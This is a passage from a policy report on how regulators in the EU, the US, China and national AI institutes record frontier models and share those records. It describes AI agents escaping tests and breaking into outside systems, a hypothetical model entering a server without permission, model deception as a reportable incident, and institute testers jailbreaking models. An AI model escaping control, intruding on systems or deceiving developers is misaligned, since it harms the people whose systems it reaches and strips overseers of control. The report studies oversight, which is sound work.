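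A model trained on a larger model's answers can escape too. The Act's recitals count compute spent on generating synthetic training data. Suppose the large model, with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, writes all 10¹³ tokens used to train the small one in the registry example. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
Training the small model: 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
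Total: 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The total is just below 10²⁵, so the small model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, even though most of its ability came from a model that is. The form's question about earlier models might not reveal the connection either, because it covers models already placed on the market, and the large model may never have been released.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public. The Act creates a database for high-risk AI systems, but these are finished products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, rather than models. The published list of the code's signatories names companies but not their models.

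A regulator outside the EU therefore cannot check whether a given model is on record, which McKernon and colleagues would have allowed any member of the public to do. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to leave a model that anyone can buy off a public list, since its name and developer are already public, but it is a better reason when a company has notified the Commission of a model during training and not announced it. The Commission could publish the names of released models first, which would help foreign authorities use the same name for the same model.

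### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August.

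Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers of such models received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The other requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Several later reports merge the two groups, which makes the safety inquiry look larger than Euractiv's account suggests.

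Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The companies still had a legal duty to answer, but according to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first request risks a fine only after the Commission has sent another. Mondaq's account sounds stricter, saying that a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request. If Euractiv is right, a company can gain some time by not replying to the first request.

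The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent the requests but did not name the recipients, as Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports. In October, it was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. Virkkunen then told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. These may well have been the August requests rather than a new round, since she had named the same subjects in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), connected the requests she described with the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had reportedly judged that the documents the two companies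 disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, although both had also briefed the Commission.

A request for information can lead to an investigation, but it does not imply that the company broke the law. Some of the press nonetheless called this an investigation. The Commission says the Act has already made companies hand over information, but Regnier declined to say what it was, so outsiders can't tell whether the requests produced good records.

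### The dispute over trade secrets

Article 78 of the Act obliges authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain. Gauci, a Maltese lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that the article protects companies too well. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, while a company can often delay them by asserting that something is secret. Gauci would require companies to justify each secrecy claim within 30 days or give the regulator access to the material in a secure environment. He relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to withhold its methods, and that an authority or a court had to weigh the interests in each case.

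According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the Act protects confidential information because authorities need to trust one another to cooperate, and because careless handling could damage trade secrets, national security or criminal proceedings. A Model Report may describe weaknesses that the company has not repaired. If companies expect leaks, they will write less in their reports, and the AI Office would find it hard to prove that they had left anything out.

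Gauci's criticism is weaker for general-purpose models than for the rest of the Act. Article 53 requires authorities to keep confidential any trade secrets they obtain, which assumes that companies hand them over, and under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests. The procedural rules of July 2026 also meet part of his demand. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can make a company justify its secrecy claims document by document, and can treat the material as not confidential if the company does not. These rules do not cover the earlier stage of requests for information, which is the only stage the Commission is known to have reached.

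His point about strict necessity matters more for sharing abroad than he suggests. The AI Office may request information to assess compliance with the AI Act, but it has no evident power to collect a fact just because a foreign regulator would find it useful.

### Sending a record outside the Union

Both the AI Office and national authorities in the EU can request the technical documentation. If the forty countries where the example company sells its model include all 27 member states, only thirteen lack this access.

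For those thirteen, the legal basis for sharing is Article 78(5). As adopted in 2024, it permits the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU under five conditions. It does not require them to do so or set a deadline.

The paragraph requires the exchange to be necessary but does not specify for what purpose. After the break-in at the bank, the AI Office could easily justify sending the bank's supervisor a report of the earlier, similar incident. It would be harder to justify sending complete records of every model to thirteen countries each month in case they prove useful. Basic identifying information is probably the exception, because every later request depends on it.

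The exchange must also respect international and trade agreements. The EU's trade agreement with Britain, for example, restricts government demands for source code, with exceptions for some regulatory purposes. Such agreements should rarely affect the sharing of a model's name, compute or incident history, but they could matter if an authority wanted to pass on code or detailed training methods.

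The recipient has to be a "regulatory authority", a term the Act does not define. A bank supervisor clearly is one, although it may know little about AI. An AI institute knows a great deal about AI, but it usually can't compel or punish anybody, so it would not qualify under the ordinary meaning of the term. The argument that an institute does part of a regulator's work when it tests models for the government would be a weak basis for sending trade secrets abroad, because a company could challenge the transfer in court. A government could solve the problem by giving its institute supervisory powers in law. Alternatively, a regulator could receive the file and ask the institute for help, if the terms of the exchange allow it to pass the file on. The AI Office could also ask the company for permission to share the file, which would remove most of the trade-secret objection but would let the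 company decide whether the file is shared.

The two sides must conclude a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement before they share confidential information. The word "arrangement" suggests that an MoU could be enough, without a treaty. But an authority can't rely on Article 78(5) in an emergency unless the arrangement is already in place. The Paris Declaration would not qualify as such an arrangement because it contains no rules on how a recipient must treat another government's information.

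Finally, the arrangement must guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. EU data protection law has a formal procedure for the Commission to decide whether another country protects personal data adequately. Article 78(5) has no such procedure, so each authority that shares a file apparently has to judge for itself. It would need to consider the recipient's secrecy law, penalties for leaks, and freedom-of-information law, because a promise of secrecy would not protect a file that a journalist can obtain on request. It would also need to consider the recipient's computer security, especially if the file describes an attack that still works.

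It is unclear whether the Commission or any member state has made such an arrangement for AI. The press reports on the 2026 requests do not mention one, but this is weak evidence, since officials can sign an MoU without attracting much attention. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the names of its partners and the terms of any arrangement, which would not reveal a company's secrets.

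## Records in the United States and China, and the channel between them

Many of the companies that answer to the AI Office are American, so what foreign regulators can learn depends heavily on the United States. The US federal government required companies to report on the largest models for about fifteen months, until January 2025. It now relies on their cooperation, while three states have passed their own reporting laws. China registers AI services that the public can use, but not models as such.

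### The federal duty and its voluntary successor

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to a review by Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, companies had to keep the government informed of:

- any training under way or planned, and the security around it
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
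- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses

An official would have heard of a model before its training began, much earlier than under the McKernon design. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster performs 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. The government would therefore have known which companies could cross the threshold, whatever they said about their plans.

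No existing model was above the threshold when the order was issued, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the government had little time to check whether companies' reports were accurate. All three state laws still use the threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes for Illinois.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed a new AI order. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argues that the order, like the earlier review, rests on the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does. But this time companies take part voluntarily. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, but Trump cut this to 30 after the industry objected.

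The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that these agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, then set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design the voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

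This produces little record of the model. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the framework gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the model is covered. In the hypothetical case, the company's staff would already have used the model for six months. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A foreign regulator can't align its threshold with one it isn't allowed to see, and it may not learn that a model on sale in its country is covered.

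The American AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has separate agreements to evaluate models before release. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The agreements let CAISI test models and keep its own results, some of which it may be able to discuss with institutes abroad, but they depend on the companies' consent. It is also unclear whether the new framework will contribute to CAISI's work or operate separately. If they operate separately, the federal government could hold two files on the same model, one of them classified, that nobody compares.

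On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could make a company's records more reliable. But the accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to give those records to the American government or a foreign one.

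### What companies file with three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed a first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December. Amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

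| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; for incidents, also the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
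| Statement about the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws apply above 10²⁶ FLOP and count later training by the developer toward that threshold, so they cover the model in the registry example only after its further training. Most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train such a model without sending the state any summary of its internal use.

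By the time it releases a model, the company must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large companies also include summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. Illinois calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format. None of the laws requires the report to state the model's compute, size or parent model, so a reader could not tell from it that a cheaper model derives from a larger one.

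The summaries of internal use are more unusual, because they can reach a state before a model goes on sale. On a three-month schedule, the company in the example would send two during its seven months of internal use. Each would summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A summary can cover several models and doesn't have to identify each one, so an official may learn that a company is running something risky internally without learning which model it is or whether the company later sold it.

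### Why the two incidents might go unreported

In the hypothetical example, the company told its home authority that the model had entered a server without permission. None of the three states would clearly have required this. A "critical safety incident" means one of the following:

- theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
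- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by the model to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

If nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer, the server incident probably falls outside all four. The later break-in at the bank probably does too, unless the damage was enormous. The derivative model that got into the bank was also probably too small to count as a frontier model under these laws. California and Illinois encourage companies to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

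If an incident does qualify, the reporting form must include the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The form doesn't have to include the model's name. A careful company would mention it in the description, but an agency that wanted to search its reports by model would have to add a field. New York and Illinois could easily do this when they design their forms, before either law takes effect.

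### Registers of companies, and one audit

From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require a disclosure statement from any large developer whose frontier models operate in the state. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Both states will publish the names of the companies that file. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a fine of $1,000 a day for filing late or leaving false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would cost a company with $500 million in revenue less than 0.1% of that revenue.

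These registers list companies rather than models. But under both laws, the statement must contain all the information the state office requires. The New York office also has broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. It could probably ask each company for a list of its frontier models, including those in internal use. That would come close to the registry Hadfield and her colleagues proposed, without requiring a new law.

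Checking is weak in all three states, though Illinois does the most. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's law as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. But the audit covers the company's compliance with its duties, so the auditor doesn't have to test any model. The auditor does see unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and must report serious departures from the rules. An auditor who compared the internal-use summaries with the company's assessments could discover that a summary was misleading. The state receives a copy with sensitive passages removed. If the company removed too much, state officials could know that a problem exists but not what it is.

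The federal government may also end up collecting these records instead of the states. Each state law lets a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if the state approves the rule. Only New York would still require a copy of every incident report. A bipartisan congressional draft from June 2026 would go further and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Foreign regulators would find it easier to deal with a single federal collection than with three state ones, as long as Congress did not abolish the state duties before creating federal ones.

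### Whether the states can share with foreign authorities

California law allows state officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Illinois General Assembly wrote almost the same list. Neither list includes a foreign authority, and a court would probably read such a specific list as complete. Neither list applies to the summaries of internal use. A foreign authority that wanted a Californian incident report would therefore have to ask the federal government, and California might not have sent the report there.

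New York is more promising. Its office may, at its discretion, send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and it may consider the need for coordination when deciding. The law neither names nor excludes foreign governments. New York's financial regulator supervises branches of foreign banks, so it is used to dealing with authorities abroad and may be more willing than an emergency agency to rely on this wording to share information with them.

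Each of the three laws exempts these reports from its state's freedom-of-information law, but that exemption would not bind a recipient abroad. Unlike Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, New York's provision does not require the recipient to promise confidentiality. It also does not limit how the recipient uses the reports or set a rule on originator consent. A careful office would put these terms in a memorandum of understanding before sending anything. If a company challenged the transfer, the office would still have to defend its reading of two ambiguous words.

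Employees are another source of information. California's law forbids companies to punish staff responsible for handling safety incidents for reporting serious dangers to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not name foreign regulators, so an employee who told the EU's AI Office about the server incident would need some other protection.

### China's two filings

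The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, collects two kinds of filing. The older one dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that China announced in 2021. According to Convergence Analysis, it first targeted systems that choose what people see on apps such as TikTok, and later rules extended it to systems that generate text, sound, images or video. The filing requirement applies to algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

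A company files within ten working days of starting its service, giving its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. If the filing is complete, the regulator has thirty working days to issue a number and publish the entry. The company must then show the number in its app or on its website. It has ten working days to report a change and twenty to cancel the entry after closing the service. McKernon and colleagues would let developers wait up to six months to correct an entry.

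The filing for generative AI services requires more. The company first assesses its own service by checking a sample of the training data for unlawful material and asking the model test questions. It submits the results to the regulator's office in its province, which reviews them and runs its own tests before passing the file to the national office. If the national office accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list with its name, company, province, filing number and date. The full assessment stays confidential.

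A company that builds a product on somebody else's registered model goes through a shorter local procedure. It must display the model's name and number in the product, which helps a supervisor who knows only the product's name identify the model. None of the American laws has an equivalent.

The regulator announced that 302 generative services had completed the national procedure by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The number must be much higher now, but it counts services rather than frontier models, and most of these services probably use models far below the American threshold. But anyone abroad can read the list, which does not seem to be true of the EU's list of models with systemic risk.

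Convergence Analysis judged that the registry mainly served to align algorithms with the political and social aims of the Chinese Communist Party. The rules for the self-assessment support this judgment, since they focus on the content a model produces for users. A foreign bank supervisor who obtained a full file would learn a lot about prohibited content but perhaps nothing about whether the model can break into a server.

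### Models that never reach the Chinese public

Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's rules on generative services apply only if a company offers such a service to the public in mainland China, however much compute it used. When the rules apply, regulators can look back at how the company trained the model, including the data and its labelling.

A Chinese company that, like the company in the example, used its model only internally at home and sold a derivative only abroad would apparently never have to file. The American state laws would cover a model above 10²⁶ FLOP used the same way, but the states would collect little information about it.

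Open-weight models are another gap. Zhao said that merely releasing weights publicly may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Companies that use the weights to run a public service in China would have to register that service themselves. Someone who downloads the weights in another country does not have to register, and neither the developer nor the Chinese regulator can track every copy.

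The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2026, recommends that developers validate safety during training. The risks it lists include models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves. However, Zhao stressed that the framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to stay inside a laboratory. It also doesn't require a filing, so the authorities may recognise these risks without having a record of which models pose them.

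China's rules on generative services require officials to keep trade secrets and state secrets confidential, and don't provide a legal route for sharing information with foreign regulators. Foreign regulators can't easily get the information from companies either, because China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the EU's AI Office is such a body, but a Chinese company would have good reason to consult the Chinese government before answering a request from it.

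### When national security blocks sharing with allies

American rules can also cut off close allies. In June 2026, Trump cited national security and ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The company disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, The National reported. An order based on nationality applies to officials from allied governments as well as to other foreigners. At the G7 summit a few days later, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest. The Europeans wanted Washington to treat them as trusted partners.

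The order concerned access to models, but the same reasoning can easily extend to parts of a record. American export rules can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. A detailed account of how a company built a model might count as controlled information if the government decided to control that technology, but the model's name and release date should not.

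Classification is a separate obstacle. The June order classifies the measurement of models' cyber capabilities, so before warning a foreign bank supervisor about a result, an official would need to get it declassified or use an intelligence channel, which most bank supervisors can't access. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. This doesn't forbid sharing with allies, but an official who is unsure whether a file might leak has a strong reason not to share it.

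Two governments can give a company conflicting orders. Under the EU's procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights. An American company whose own government forbids it to give foreigners access could not obey both. It might choose to pay the European fine, since defying a national security order could have far worse consequences.

Allies would be safer with an arrangement that names the authorities and the types of information in advance, and still applies when Washington restricts the model itself. The idea of trusted partners does not guarantee this. According to The National, the partners could be countries or companies. If they were only companies, a European bank might get the model while its supervisor did not.

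### The US–China channel

The United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems that summer. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the talks "very successful", The Indian Express reported. The US government had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI-related incidents that affect national security.

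On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The United States said both sides had accepted the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued the American use of the term.

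Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline or the names of the offices that will exchange notices. These gaps matter more than the different names, which may make little difference. No notice sent through the channel is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that the channel is unused, because governments would probably keep a real notice secret.

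Zhao thought the most practical places to start were incident notification, uncontrollable agents, and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Neither country gains if an agent that nobody controls attacks the other's hospitals. He expected wider cooperation to be difficult because safety is tied to competition over chips, computing power and models. China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, so it is not an obvious place for confidential records.

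The channel can't be faster than domestic reporting. Suppose an American company's model gets into a computer in China and causes injuries there. Under California's law alone, the company would ordinarily have 15 days to tell the state, which may then tell Washington, which may then tell Beijing. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, but that could be a local police force. The federal government would do better to ask companies for direct reports of any incident that reaches another country.

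### Why an incident notice is not a model record

An incident notice helps the recipient stop something happening now. In the case of the computer in China, the useful facts would be the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, the signs it left behind and whether it is still running. The American government could supply these without revealing the model's size, training data or even its name. Rivals can therefore exchange notices, but Beijing might learn very little about American models from even a long series of them.

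A model record has to exist before anything goes wrong. It links the version in internal use to the one on sale, and each incident to earlier ones. Even with a notice about the earlier server incident, the bank's supervisor in the hypothetical case could not have known, without a record, that the product it was looking at was derived from the same model. The supervisor would also need the record to be up to date, whereas a notice only has to be accurate about one event.

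The United States and China are unlikely to exchange full records, because a list of models in internal use, with their compute, would show each government how far ahead the other was. But their notices could include one element of a record, a random code for each model, with almost no downside. The sender would use the same code in every notice about that model or its derivatives. The recipient could then tell when several incidents had a common source, which is often the most important thing to know, without learning which company or model was involved.

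The recipient could not check the codes, and a government that wanted to hide a pattern could assign a new code each time. The sender would also need accurate records to know which models are related. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can be sure of having such records under its present laws.

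## Exchange between national AI institutes

An AI institute can add independent test results to a model record, which neither the developer nor most regulators can supply. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and an international network now has ten members. The members exchange testing methods fairly openly. There is much less evidence that they exchange unpublished results on particular models, which a bank supervisor abroad would find more useful than the methods.

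### Testing by consent

Most institutes are not regulators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but that AISI can't compel companies to share those models. In *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026), the director of Korea's institute says it sees itself as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator. The main exception in the network is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models.

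An institute that needs a company's consent to access its models has to be careful about sharing what it learns. Its agreement with the company may restrict who can see the results. Even if it doesn't, the company can refuse to supply its next model if it finds that its secrets have reached another government. The company therefore has, in effect, the same veto over sharing that originator consent would give an authority.

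Secrecy law can further restrict the sharing of American results. The American institute's agreements allow it to test models in classified environments, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). By May 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. Companies often supplied versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which helps testers find out what a model can do. But a foreign regulator that received only the score could easily overestimate what an ordinary customer can make the model do.

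### The British–American tests of 2024

On 1 April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. They agreed to share information on the capabilities and risks of models, work towards common testing methods, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges.

The two institutes went further than that minimum and tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out that October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out in December. Both institutes had access to each model, ran separate tests, and published the results together a few weeks after its release. The Sonnet tests covered biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.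 The o1 tests covered the same subjects except safeguards.

The cyber results for o1 show why a record needs more than a score. The American institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. At its "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. Officials who each saw only one institute's figures would disagree about whether o1 was ahead of its rivals, though neither institute need have made a mistake, because they used different tasks.

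The published reports include methods and overall scores, but not how much unpublished material the institutes showed each other. The tests are therefore good evidence that two governments can examine the same unreleased model, but weaker evidence that they exchanged confidential files.

### The relationship in 2026

The two institutes still work together on methods, and have written a joint paper on how to analyse the logs of AI tests. AISI's access to models has been much less reliable. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

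Later that month, the United States asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain. ITPro, citing Politico, attributes the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless the Americans had finished their own review first.

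The US had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was soon testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Neither government appears to have cancelled the 2024 memorandum, but it did not guarantee Britain access.

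In December, AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed "Zero Energy", a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. Because the results were public and named the models, any regulator could read this warning without a memorandum.

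The American institute has become a less useful source for foreign governments. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials said the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so the British have more money for testing. They also publish more, but the United States has more influence over which models they can test.

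### The network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At that meeting they committed to sharing the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", along with research and technical tools.

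In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator (DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure AI. This focus made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to cooperate, but it also moved the network further from exchanging warnings about particular models.

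The network's members had carried out three joint testing exercises by mid-2025:

- In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its use of several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. Small differences in how they set up the tests could change the scores.
- In early 2025, nine members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated graders needed human checking.
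- In mid-2025, members tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led work on cyber-attacks. The participants concentrated on problems with the tests and did not try to rank the models.

Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 all had publicly available weights, so the institutes could test them without asking for a non-public version. The exercises produced results on these models, but their main purpose was to improve the tests. The exercises don't show that members would tell one another about a dangerous finding in an unreleased model.

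### The guidance of July 2026

The network completed its first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It contains no results on named models.

Much of the advice is about making scores comparable. Testers often have to adjust their instructions to get a model's best performance, and a score is misleading if it comes from the same questions they used to make those adjustments. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, a tester might use 4 to explore the model's behaviour, 150 to refine the instructions, and the remaining 46 only for the final score.

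Testers should also keep full logs and note the model version, the company serving it, the settings and whether safeguards were on. NAAIMES warns that two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it. Any shared model record should include these details.

The margin of error also matters when institutes compare test results. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian institute wrote for the network of national institutes, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% doesn't show that a second model is better.

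The guidance does not cover how to test agents, safeguards or a model's behavioural tendencies, or how to interpret results. An authority would most need guidance on these subjects after the hypothetical server incident. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Better methods would make exchanged results easier to understand, but members would still have to decide whether to exchange them.

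### What the 2026 agreements promise

Several members have also made bilateral agreements. The table compares three of them, using the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety* (2026), DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, Canada's announcement of its agreement with Korea, and the Cabinet Office's text of the UK–Canada agreement.

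| Agreement | Information to exchange | Joint work |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia, May | Emerging capabilities and risks, testing practices, research findings | Research on measuring and managing risks; possible staff exchanges |
| Canada–Korea, July | Technologies, risks, methods, tools, evaluations and guidelines | Testing tools, standards and ways to reduce risk; regular consultations |
| UK–Canada, October | Frontier risks and capabilities, evaluation methods, lessons on resilience; sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels | Standards; possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

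None of these descriptions names a model or developer, sets a deadline, or commits either side to sending a particular result. The Canada–Korea promise to exchange information on "evaluations" could cover confidential scores or only how each institute runs its tests. The UK–Australia agreement was partly a plan for the future, since Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed. Such agreements are still useful because officials who already talk regularly will know whom to call in an emergency.

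Of the three texts, only the UK–Canada one names a route for sensitive reports, which is the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, whose intelligence services have exchanged secrets for decades. In June 2026, their cyber security agencies jointly warned business leaders that AI would transform cyber risk within months, but that warning was public and so is not an example of sharing sensitive reports. The UK–Canada text does not define a sensitive report or specify who may read one.

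Using these channels solves part of the security problem, since both governments already have cleared staff and protected systems. But six of the network's ten members are outside the alliance. Intelligence services also usually insist that recipients get the originator's consent before passing information on. If Britain warned Canada about a model through this route, Canadian officials would probably need British permission before telling a bank supervisor. If the warning contained American intelligence, Britain might have to ask Washington first. The two governments could avoid some of this delay by preparing a short, unclassified version of each warning when they write the secret one.

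### Thurnherr's three tiers

None of these agreements gives an official much help in deciding whether to send a particular result. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to decide. The information must first have some benefit for the network, such as building trust, agreement or the ability to test models. The official then asks two questions:

1. Does it contain sensitive or proprietary information?
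2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security?

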